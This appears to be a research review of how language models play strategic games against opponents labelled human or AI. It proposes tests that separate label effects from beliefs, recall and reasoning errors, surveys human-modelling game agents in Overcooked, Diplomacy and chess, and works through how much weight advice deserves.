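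## Tests that change the label, the evidence or the game

A model may act on a different belief from the one it states, and a lost payoff doesn't show what went wrong. Experiments that change one thing at a time can help with both problems. Researchers can replace the word "human" with "AI", give the model evidence about its opponents, or choose a game in which a low opinion of people should have a different effect or none at all.

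### The same moves under two labels

Suppose a model is given a list of an opponent's past moves before it plays. Half of the prompts say the opponent is human and half say it is an AI, but the moves are identical. Any difference between the model's predictions for the two should shrink as the list gets longer.

Arad and Rubinstein's money-request game can show how quickly this should happen. Suppose the model thinks that a human opponent has a 20 percent chance of being at level 2 and a machine has an 80 percent chance, and that all other opponents are at level 1. Level-2 players request 18 in 60 percent of rounds, 19 in 20 percent and 20 in the rest. Level-1 players request 19 in 60 percent of rounds, 18 in 20 percent and 20 in the rest. A request for 18 is therefore three times as likely to come from a level-2 player, and by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds of level 2 by three:

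odds after n requests for 18 = starting odds × 3^n

The starting odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a human and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a machine. Five requests for 18 multiply both odds by 243, giving 60.75 for the human and 972 for the machine, which correspond to chances of 98.4 and 99.9 percent.

| Requests for 18 seen | Chance of level 2, human | Chance of level 2, machine | Gap in points | Chance for a human if their moves count half |
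|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 60.0 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 42.9% | 92.3% | 49.5 | 30.2% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 97.3% | 28.1 | 42.9% |
| 3 | 87.1% | 99.1% | 12.0 | 56.5% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 99.7% | 4.4 | 69.2% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 99.9% | 1.5 | 79.6% |

So a gap of 60 points should shrink to less than 2. The last column shows a player who learns normally about machines but gives each human move only half its proper weight, so each one multiplies the odds by about 1.7 instead of 3. For this player, the gap is still 20 points after five moves. A pure label effect would leave the gap in the model's choices in place however long the list was.

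Most of this difference may not show up in the model's requests. With a bonus of 20, requesting 17 is better than requesting 18 once the chance of level 2 is above about 56 percent. A player who learns normally should request 17 from the start against the machine, and after two moves against the human. The player who gives human moves half weight switches to 17 after three moves. Researchers would need to ask for the probability of level 2 as well, or test many lists of different lengths.

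This test can't show that the starting beliefs were wrong. A player who began with a 5 percent chance for humans would reach 93 percent after the same five moves, and a few more moves would remove nearly all of the mistake's effect. To check the starting beliefs, researchers have to compare them with data on how people play.

Identical lists of moves can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine if people are less consistent. If a human request for 18 were only 1.5 times as likely to come from a level-2 player, five such requests would raise the chance that the person is level 2 to 66 percent, and a gap of 34 points between person and machine would be justified. After 15 requests the chance would be 99 percent, so a longer list leaves less room for a justified gap. Researchers can also keep both labels truthful by finding a person and a program that made the same moves.

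In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people bid in a live all-pay auction, and separately varied who the opponent was and what they told participants about it. With the opponent held fixed, telling people that it was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 percent of the prize's value. Telling them that it might be an optimising machine lowered the price by 8.8 percent. The labels seemed to change how often people raised their bids when they were already ahead, but not how often they responded when behind. So labels can change how people play even when those people can watch what the opponent does.

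### How models learn from an opponent's moves

A model that ignores a record of human play may be bad at learning from records. Rock-paper-scissors is a good test of this, because the only way to win consistently is to find a pattern in the opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in games of 300 rounds. The opponents were 15 programs. Some followed a simple rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's own moves and countered them.

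Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the programs with simple rules. They found the patterns much sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. People won only about as often as they would by chance against the three most complex of these programs, while the three models failed only against the most complex one. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

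Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to find short programs that predicted each player's choices. For people, the program that best balanced simplicity and accuracy tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even more detailed record. These programs are hypotheses about how the players chose, since a program can predict a choice without working the way the player does.

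If GPT-5.1 learned quickly from a record labelled "AI" and slowly from the same record labelled "human", a general inability to learn would be a poor explanation of the difference. Zhang and Sarkar found that models inferred an artificial opponent's level from 30 past moves, which supports the same point for other games.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also used rock-paper-scissors, with opponents programmed to reason at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people. In a second game, three other models all earned more when the researchers asked them to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. This included Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were right less often than chance. Asking for a prediction can evidently change how a model plays, so a test that changes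 the opponent's label should ask for a prediction under both labels or neither.

These two studies varied the opponent's behaviour but not its label. Kim changed the label but showed no past moves. Nobody seems to have given language models identical records of past moves under both labels. That test would be easy to run and is the most direct way to find out whether the models discount evidence about people.

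### Giving the model the real distribution

Researchers can show the model every guess that a group made, instead of a few moves, and tell it that the other guesses in the contest will be drawn at random from this list. The best guess then depends only on the list, so the model has no reason to adjust for the possibility that the new players are smarter than the old ones.

The clearest version of the test shows each list of guesses under both labels. The table gives the best guess in a large two-thirds game against each of two lists, the Bonn students' first guesses and the guesses Kim's 28 models made when playing other AIs.

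| Guesses on the list | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Bonn students | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Kim's 28 models | 5.8 | 5.8 |

A player that uses the evidence should change its guess between the rows but not between the columns. A difference between the columns is either an effect of the label or a sign that the model gives the list less weight when it comes from one kind of player.

If the test uses only truthful labels, it shows whether the gap moves to its warranted size. The Bonn students would be a poor choice, because the gap Kim reported is already close to the warranted one. Researchers should choose a group for which the two gaps differ widely, such as the readers of the *Financial Times*, and report both guesses as well as the gap.

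If the gap moves to its warranted size, wrong beliefs are the most likely cause of the original error. Similarly, Bohren and colleagues halved the difference in wages by showing employers the true averages. The remaining half is hard to interpret, because the employers may have kept some of their old beliefs or had other reasons for paying people differently.

Adding information can also weaken a label's effect, which makes it harder to interpret a gap that disappears. Sobotka and colleagues found that the names of the actions influenced models much less when the prompt stated a belief about the opponent's strategy. The word "human" might lose some of its influence in the same way. A model would then play well when given the list and return to its earlier play without it.

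*BehaviorBench* did part of this test by showing models the averages of earlier rounds, but only with human opponents, so it can't show whether the models would have used those averages differently against machines. Neither Kim nor Alekseenko and colleagues gave models the real distribution of guesses.

### Games where beliefs do not matter

In the two-player guessing game, a guess of 0 can never lose, so no belief about how people play justifies guessing differently against a human than against a machine. If a model guesses 20 against a human and 0 against a machine, the difference can't be a correct response to human play.

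In Alekseenko and colleagues' tests of the two-player game, GPT-4o guessed higher against a student than against a conference participant. The label itself may not have caused this difference, because the model, like most students, may have missed that 0 is the dominant guess. A player who treats the two-player game like a large one will guess higher against someone they expect to guess high. GPT-4o probably did so because it reasoned poorly and held different beliefs about the two opponents.

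Researchers could first ask each model which of two numbers is closer to two thirds of their average, and keep only the models that correctly answer that it is always the lower one. They could also use a game with a more obvious dominant strategy, such as the version of the earlier choice between A and B where B always pays more. If a model chooses A more often when its opponent is labelled "human", a label effect is the natural explanation.

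A single round of the prisoner's dilemma is less suitable, even though defecting earns a player more points whatever the opponent does. A model might cooperate more with people because it gives weight to their points as well as its own, so its cooperation wouldn't show how it rates their reasoning. This test works best with games where the player's choice doesn't affect what the opponent earns.

In the ultimatum game, the responder doesn't need to predict anything either, because the offer is already known. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used this game to test whether 12 open models respond to payoffs. The models received offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100 in both the usual game and a changed version where refusing earned the responder 40 points instead of nothing. In the changed version, a responder who wants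 points should refuse offers below 40 and accept offers above 40.

Only a small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did this reliably. It refused more than 95 percent of offers of up to 37 points and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two other models moved their threshold part of the way towards 40, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including offers of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. If a model plays like this, a difference between its choices against humans and against machines is weak evidence about its beliefs.

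All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the Qwen3 models had their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models may do much better. Bin Tareaf did not compare human and AI labels. Alekseenko and colleagues changed the opponent in the two-player guessing game, but every opponent was human. Both studies would benefit from comparing human and AI labels in a game with an obvious dominant strategy.

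### Games that reverse the adjustment

A player who expects people to guess high should guess higher against them in the ordinary guessing game. Economists call the actions in such a game strategic complements, because the best response rises when the others' actions rise. When actions are strategic substitutes, the best response falls instead, so the same belief about people should lead the player to choose a lower action.

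Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger compared two such games in 2009. In both, players choose a number from 0 to 100. In one, the target is 2/3 × (average + 30), so the actions are complements. In the other, it is 100 − 2/3 × average, so the actions are substitutes. The equilibrium is 60 in both games, because 2/3 × (60 + 30) = 60 and 100 − 2/3 × 60 = 60. The table shows the best guess in a large group.

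| Expected average of the others | Best guess with complements | Best guess with substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 66.7 | 64.4 | 55.6 |

Suppose a model predicts that people will average 50 and machines 60. It should guess 6.7 points lower against people than against machines in the game with complements, and 6.7 points higher in the game with substitutes. If the label "human" itself made the model name higher numbers, its guesses against people would be higher in both games.

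If both the label itself and the model's beliefs about how people play affect its guess, we can separate the two effects, assuming that the model expects the same averages in both games and that the label has the same effect in both. Suppose the model guesses 4 points lower against people in the game with complements and 8 points higher in the game with substitutes. The label then raises the guess by half the sum of these gaps, (−4 + 8)/2 = 2 points. The effect of beliefs should change direction between the games, so it is half the difference, (8 + 4)/2 = 6 points, downward with complements and upward with substitutes.

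The assumption about averages can easily fail, because a less sophisticated player does not always choose a lower number. With complements, players at levels 0 to 3 choose 50, 53.3, 55.6 and 57.0, which rise towards 60. With substitutes, they choose 50, 66.7, 55.6 and 63.0, which alternate below and above 60. A model that expects level-1 people and perfectly rational machines should guess 55.6 against people in both games. That is 4.4 points lower than its guess against machines each time, which would look like a label effect. Researchers should therefore ask the model what average it expects, or tell it the average.

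The same jumps help explain how people play. With substitutes, some players choose numbers that are too high and others choose numbers that are too low, so their errors partly cancel out. With complements, all the errors are on the same side, and each player who expects them has a reason to move further from the equilibrium. *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which play was significantly further from equilibrium with complements than with substitutes. *The effect of strategic environment and group size in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Sutan and Willinger, 2015) reports an experiment in which this difference appeared in groups of eight but not in groups of two.

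If its machine opponents play the equilibrium, a calibrated model in a group of eight should probably adjust more for people in the game with complements than in the one with substitutes, because people are further from the equilibrium with complements. A model that makes the same large adjustment in both games has probably misjudged at least one of them.

A player may also change strategy because people are hard to predict, even without thinking that those people reason badly. *Granny versus Game Theorist* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2006) studied this with 54 participants in Bonn, nearly all students. Some played against two real people who had recorded their moves earlier. One was a grandmother from a village in East Germany who had raised eight children, and the other was a successful professor of game theory. Other participants played only against the grandmother or against each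 other. Everyone played 12 small games, some with complements and some with substitutes, and learned no results until the end.

In one game, a safe action earned about 71 points whatever the opponent did. A riskier action earned 100 points, or almost nothing if the opponent chose a particular column. The safe action is better if the chance of that column is above about 29 percent, or if the player has no confidence in any estimate of that chance. Economists call this lack of confidence ambiguity. The participants played more cautiously against the grandmother than against the game theorist. Their play against the grandmother did not differ significantly from play against fellow students, but only nine participants provided the data on students.

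A language model that plays safe against humans may be unsure what they will do, or it may expect them to choose low actions. Theoretical results set out by Eichberger and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish these explanations. In games with complements, doubt makes a cautious player choose a lower action if the player benefits from higher actions by the opponent, and a higher action if the player is harmed by them. Expecting low actions from the opponent lowers the player's own action in both cases. Comparing the model's play against humans in the two kinds of game could therefore help show which explanation is right.

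The main studies of how models play against humans and AIs don't include such a comparison. Kim used only the ordinary guessing game, in which the actions are complements. Ballestero and colleagues' pair of naming games comes closest, but those games have no lower or higher actions that would show how well a model expects people to reason.

### Unfamiliar games and changed payoffs

A model that guesses 22 in the two-thirds game may be predicting that people will guess 33, or it may be repeating advice from its training data that 22 is a good guess. Changing the game so that 22 is no longer a good answer can separate these explanations.

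One test reverses the game by making the target 33.3 plus two thirds of the average. The equilibrium is then 100 instead of 0, and the level-2 guess is 77.8 instead of about 22. A model that still guesses 22 has probably recalled it. The order of the guesses against humans and AIs should also reverse. If a model guesses 20 against humans and 0 against AIs in the ordinary game, it should guess about 80 and 100 in the reversed one, provided its beliefs about the players stay the same. A model that has only learned to connect "human" with higher numbers would still guess higher against people.

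When researchers change a game, the old data on human play may no longer apply. Without new data, they can see whether a model has recalled an answer, but they can't calculate the warranted gap. The new games for which Manning and Horton collected human choices would be a good starting point.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that recall is a serious concern, at least in weaker models. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, answered textbook games perfectly. They then gave it random payoff tables for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Even counting the best of four attempts, it came close to the equilibrium in only 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Always choosing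 the action with the best worst case would have come close in 72, 74 and 28 percent of these games, respectively.

Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success in the smallest games from 34 to 10 percent. After training on games with two and three actions, it succeeded in 61 percent of games with five, so the original failure was not a fixed limit of the model. The drop in success from textbook games to random ones overstates the role of memory, because solving a random zero-sum game often requires mixing actions in exact proportions, whereas the best choice in a single prisoner's dilemma is simply to defect. A fairer comparison would keep the same games and change only their names or payoffs.

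Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the action names and payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. They tested several Claude models up to Claude Sonnet 4, along with DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Renaming the actions made little difference to the stronger models but made Mistral Large less consistent. Changing the payoffs caused more problems than renaming the actions.

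In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the researchers tripled the points that paper wins from rock. At the new equilibrium, a player chooses scissors 60 percent of the time and rock and paper 20 percent each, because scissors beats paper and is the only move not involved in the tripled outcome. Many models still chose each move about a third of the time, which is the textbook strategy for the ordinary game. An opponent who noticed this could play paper every time and earn an average of (3 + 0 − 1)/3, or two thirds of a point, per round.

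Qwen3-32B, a model in Bin Tareaf's experiment, also seemed to apply a familiar human threshold where it didn't fit. When refusing an offer earned 40 points, the model refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Its cutoff was close to the usual human one of about a third of the total. In a repeated game where cooperating was always better, the same model never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Defecting in the last round is common in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it had no benefit here.

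Not all results point to recall. The models Zhang and Sarkar tested handled a new ring game and a money-request game with unfamiliar numbers quite well, though they were also newer than most of the models Georgousis and colleagues tested. Others have begun to build larger collections of new games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) generate games automatically so that tests don't depend on a fixed set of famous ones.

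A useful control in all these experiments is to make changes that should not affect a model's play, such as reordering a list or rewording a sentence. Most such changes had no significant effect, but a few had very large ones. Bin Tareaf found that listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. If changing "human" to "AI" shifts a model's play by 10 points, researchers need to know how much these other changes shift it.

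The studies of changed and unfamiliar games show that models sometimes recall answers. They have not compared play against opponents labelled human with play against opponents labelled AI, so they don't show how much of any gap between the two comes from recall.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to the gap between a model's play against humans and its play against machines. The column on complements and substitutes assumes that the model expects people to choose lower numbers than machines in both games.

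| Explanation | Same record under both labels | Real distributions given | Dominant strategy | Complements and substitutes | Unfamiliar game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs and correct responses | Closes as the record grows | Stays at the warranted size | No gap | Changes direction | Matches real play in the new game |
| Wrong starting belief about people or machines | Closes as the record grows | Moves to the warranted size | No gap | Changes direction, but by the wrong amount | Probably the wrong size |
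| Too little weight on evidence about people | Closes slowly or not at all | Moves only part of the way | No gap | Changes direction | Depends on the starting belief |
| Label effect | Stays open | Misses the warranted size | Gap remains | Part of it keeps the same direction | Probably remains |
| Mistakes in working out the best response | Closes as the record grows | Misses the warranted size | Gap may remain | May not change direction | Probably the wrong size |
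| Recalled answers | Stays open | Changes little | Gap may remain | Unpredictable | Old answers return, or the gap disappears |

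## Game-playing systems with a separate model of people

Researchers deliberately built some game-playing systems with a separate part used only to predict how people will play. They had these systems play real people for points, so the scores show whether playing differently against people improves results.

A separate model of people matters most in games where the players have to cooperate. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why with two small examples in which the AI assumes the human will play perfectly. In the first, the AI and the human compete. The AI picks the option that guarantees it 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the second, they share the points. The AI picks the option that leads to 8 points if the human replies well, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1.

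### Cooking with a human model

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a plate. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a neural network to imitate the players.

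One AI agent then practised with this imitation human, a second only with copies of itself, and a third with a group of other AI agents. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the other two agents usually played as if everyone would walk round in one particular direction, and they kept bumping into people until the person gave way.

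The human model helped less with real people than in simulations, perhaps because people learn to work around an inflexible partner. An inaccurate model could also make a program play worse. In simulations, a planning program did well with an exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops when its model came from a different set of human games.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether variety alone might explain their result. The imitation human was erratic, so the agent that practised with it met a wider range of situations, which might have helped even if the variety hadn't come from people. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single agent on many different kitchens.

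### Is it the humans or the variety?

Later studies made the second explanation more plausible. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with 32 AI partners, each saved at three stages of training, so that some were experts and some were useless. Playing with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than one trained with a human model, which delivered more than one trained with copies of itself. Without the weaker, earlier versions of the partners, the agent's deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and its results with real people were also significantly worse.

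The human model in that study was a weak competitor because it learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that even models trained on the larger set of recordings from 2019 do not cover all the ways real people divide the work.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the approaches in a study with 80 people, using two difficult kitchens. In the second kitchen, players could make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. The table gives average scores for four of the nine agents.

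| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| AIs at several stages of training, as in Strouse and colleagues | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| AIs trained to differ from one another | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Imitation human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Partners generated from both AI and human data | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Here the imitation human did better than the method that had beaten it in 2021. In the more complex kitchen it also beat the other group of simulated partners. Combining the two kinds of data gave the highest scores, although its lead over the imitation human was not statistically significant in the second kitchen.

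In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) still had agents practise with copies of themselves, but started each practice game from a situation that various pairs of agents had reached. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, this raised the average score with unfamiliar AI partners from 59 to 140. Much of the original failure therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible ways of working together. Gessler and colleagues tested only AI partners, but *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) took roughly the approach Carroll and colleagues had suggested and tested it with people. Its agent practised with itself in a vast range of generated kitchens, and it cooperated better with people than agents trained with many partners did.

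Two studies suggest that varied practice helps agents play with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found in tests with 40 people that practice with a variety of poor partners helps. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both partners and kitchens. In tests with 73 people, their agent scored highest of six in two kitchens where it had never practised. None of the six had learned from human data, so the result doesn't show whether a human model would have helped.

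The Overcooked studies are good evidence that an AI loses points in a cooperative game when it treats people like copies of itself, but weaker evidence that it needs a model of people in particular to solve this. An AI could also play differently with people because it is prepared for many kinds of partner, without expecting people to be worse than machines.

### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

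In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Nobody can get far without help from rivals, and in the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to show what they intend through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human players. Their agent, Diplodocus, then looked for strategies with a high value of

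expected payoff − λ × distance from human play

The distance is zero for a strategy that matches the imitation network, and grows as the strategy favours moves that people rarely make. The agent does little more than imitate people when λ is large, and plays whatever earns the most when λ is near zero. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of values of λ, so some play much as people usually do and others calculate more. It uses a very low value for nearly all of its own moves, so the model of people mainly affects what it expects others to do.

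Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one AI and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The researchers also tested the agents against a mixed group of AIs. The table shows each agent's average share of the points, which would be 14.3 percent if all seven players were equally good.

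| Agent | With people | With other AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 29% |
| Best response to the imitation network | 23% | 18% |
| Trained with copies, no human data | 13% | 13% |

The agent trained without human data did about as well as an average player, although the same method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. Adding a model of people roughly doubled the score.

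The agent in the third row treated the imitation network as an exact description of everyone else, and it did worse than Diplodocus. The difference is clear against other AIs, but the games with people don't settle it alone, because each agent's margin of error there is about four points. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that real people make fewer terrible moves than the imitation network does. An agent that best-responds to the network therefore learns to exploit blunders that people make less often.

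### Guessing where a person will look

A simpler game shows what a model of people can add to a safe equilibrium strategy. In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) had an AI hide a treasure on the left or right while a person chose where to dig. The person won a coin for choosing the correct side and lost one otherwise. The equilibrium strategy is to choose either side at random with equal probability, which breaks even on average against any opponent.

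Their AI instead assumes that a person reasons at some level and may change level after winning or losing. A level-0 person digs wherever the treasure was last time. A level-1 person expects the AI to avoid the side where they last dug, so they dig on the other side. The AI starts out uncertain about the person's level and how it changes, and updates its estimates by Bayes' rule after every round.

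Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this AI and 150 against one that chose at random, in random order and without knowing that there were two AIs. The first AI beat 27 of the 30, while the random one averaged close to zero. Using a model of people therefore earned points that equilibrium play did not.

The result doesn't show that the volunteers reasoned in levels. After a win, levels 0 and 3 both predict that the person will choose the same side again, while levels 1 and 2 predict a switch. After a loss, levels 0 and 1 predict a switch, and levels 2 and 3 a repeat. The AI only has to predict whether the person will repeat or switch, and a program with no model of levels could learn to do that too. In the 1950s, a machine by D. W. Hagelbarger that only looked for patterns in earlier rounds won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53 percent.

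The AI also guards against its own mistakes. When it estimates that a repeat and a switch are equally likely, it chooses each side half the time, which is the equilibrium strategy. Even when it is certain of the person's level, it goes against its prediction about 5 percent of the time to make its strategy harder to work out.

A fixed assumption about the level would be riskier because, as Li, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, the best response to one level can be a poor choice against another. They use the same kind of updating for self-driving cars, though only in simulated traffic.

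### A prediction that goes unused

Language models have no separate part for predicting people, but a prompt can ask them to make a prediction first. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tried this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In one game, two players prefer different options but score only if they choose the same one. The player who prefers that option earns 10 points and the other earns 7. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played a program that alternated between the options, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time.

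When asked, GPT-4 predicted the program's moves correctly from the fifth round on, but its own moves did not reflect these predictions. Once it was prompted to predict the program's move before each of its own, GPT-4 began to take turns as well.

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds of this turn-taking game and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. About half faced ordinary GPT-4, and the rest faced the version that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. With the second version, people coordinated more often and earned more in the turn-taking game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores did not differ significantly. A model can therefore play badly with people even when it can predict them, and observers could easily mistake this for a low opinion of people.

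### Contempt in chess

A model of people is harder to justify in chess, because a strong engine beats almost everyone without one. The engine's main risk is losing half a point by accepting a draw against someone it would probably have beaten. Many engines have therefore had a setting called contempt, which makes a draw count as slightly bad for the engine. The neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero has a more elaborate version, in which the user enters the engine's assumed rating advantage over the opponent and the engine adjusts its estimated chances of winning, drawing and losing.

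Suppose that an engine can force a draw, worth 0.5 points, or play on in a risky position. The chances below are invented.

| Opponent | Win | Draw | Loss | Average from playing on | Gain over the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker human | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.725 | +0.225 |
| Equally strong engine | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.45 | −0.05 |

An engine without contempt that expects perfect replies takes the draw against both the human and the other engine. One that values a draw at 0.3 plays on against both, since even against an equally strong engine playing on is worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. Playing on gains almost a quarter of a point against the human and loses a twentieth of a point against the other engine. If the engine doesn't know which opponent it faces, playing on is better as long as the chance that it faces the human is above about 18 percent.

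Contempt matters more when the engine gives odds, meaning it starts without one of its pieces. If its search assumes perfect replies, it evaluates every position as losing and has little basis for choosing one that is hard for a human. It may even trade pieces, which makes the human's task easier. Allowing for mistakes lets the engine keep the position complicated until the human makes one.

In 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2.5–1.5 in four games with small handicaps such as a missing pawn. But in 2020 it gave the grandmaster David Smerdon a knight and lost 5–1. Neither match compared Komodo with and without its contempt setting, so the results show how large a handicap human mistakes can make up for, but not how many points the setting is worth.

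### How far to trust a model of people

The 18 percent in the chess example depends on knowing how badly the player does if the opponent is not the expected one. In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling, who worked on computer poker, proposed a general way to handle this, called a restricted Nash response. The player imagines an opponent who follows the model with probability q and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most. The player then picks the strategy with the highest average payoff against this imaginary opponent. This strategy is the best response to the model when q is 1 and an equilibrium strategy when q is 0.

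In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, paper is the best response to a model in which people play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.25 points. But an opponent who anticipates paper can beat it by playing scissors every time. The table shows the restricted Nash response for each range of q.

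| Trust in the model (q) | Strategy | Average if the model is right | Worst possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 0.89 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 0.89 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. It is a restricted Nash response, so no other strategy with the same worst case earns more against the model.

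The method suits games where the opponent wants the player to lose. A partner in Overcooked has no reason to choose the most harmful move, so planning for that move would be too cautious. Diplomacy falls between these two cases, and Diplodocus takes a milder approach by allowing for people who play better than the imitation network.

This kind of caution affects how to interpret the gap between a model's play against humans and its play against machines. Suppose people really do play rock half the time, while the machines choose each move with equal probability. A player with q = 0.8 who uses each move equally often against the machines will play paper 33 percent of the time against them and 67 percent of the time against people, an observed gap of 33 percentage points. The best response to people is to play paper every time, so the warranted gap is 67 points and the excess gap is about −33.

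This player's model of people is exactly right, and it holds back only in case the model is wrong, but a researcher might conclude that it fails to see how predictable people are. The scores in Diplomacy and penny-matching show that playing differently against people can be correct, and Diplodocus's lead over the pure best response suggests that adjusting only partly toward that response can be correct too. But caution doesn't explain why a player would hold back only against people, no matter how much of their play it has seen.

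## Discounting what people say

Kim suggests that AI models with a low opinion of human strategic reasoning may also "discount human input" and dominate decisions when they work with people. But the experiment only measured guesses in a game where players have to predict what people will do, not how much models rely on what people tell them. Kim leaves it to future research to test whether models defer to human judgment when they should.

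The inference works only if people who take one or two steps of reasoning in a guessing game are also unreliable about other things, and often they aren't. A nurse who would guess 33 in the game may have just examined the patient whose treatment a model is planning. If she reports that the patient is allergic to penicillin, her report is as reliable as her observation, and the model has no observation of its own. It could correctly predict her guess and still be right to accept everything she says about the patient.

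### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose a model and an adviser each estimate the same number. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the model gives the advice a weight of w and its own estimate a weight of 1 − w, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − w)² × V_model + w² × V_adviser

where each V is an error variance, the average squared error of that source alone. This is smallest when

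w = V_model / (V_model + V_adviser)

Suppose the model estimates that a renovation will take 60 days, and its typical error (the square root of the variance) is 10 days. The homeowner, who has never renovated anything, expects 40 days and has a typical error of 20. The homeowner's estimate should get a weight of 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, so the model should revise its own estimate to 56 days.

If the 40-day estimate comes from a builder with a typical error of 5 days, the right weight is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, and the model should answer 44. A model that still answers 56 is giving the builder's estimate the same weight as the homeowner's.

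| Adviser | Adviser's typical error | Best weight | Combined error at a weight of 0.2 | Combined error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | 20 days | 0.2 | 8.9 days | 8.9 days |
| Builder | 5 days | 0.8 | 8.1 days | 4.5 days |

A low weight is therefore evidence of bias only if we know how accurate both the model and the adviser are. It also doesn't show whether the model wrongly believes that builders are often wrong by 20 days, or knows how accurate they are but fails to use that knowledge. Even the homeowner's advice reduces the model's typical error from 10 days to 8.9.

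The formula changes if the adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose another AI also has a typical error of 10 days, but its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's. Averaging the two estimates only reduces the error to 9.5 days. Combining the model's estimate with that of a person who has a typical error of 12 days and independent errors would reduce it to 7.7 days, so the less accurate adviser is more useful here. This is realistic because different language models often give the same answers where people would differ.

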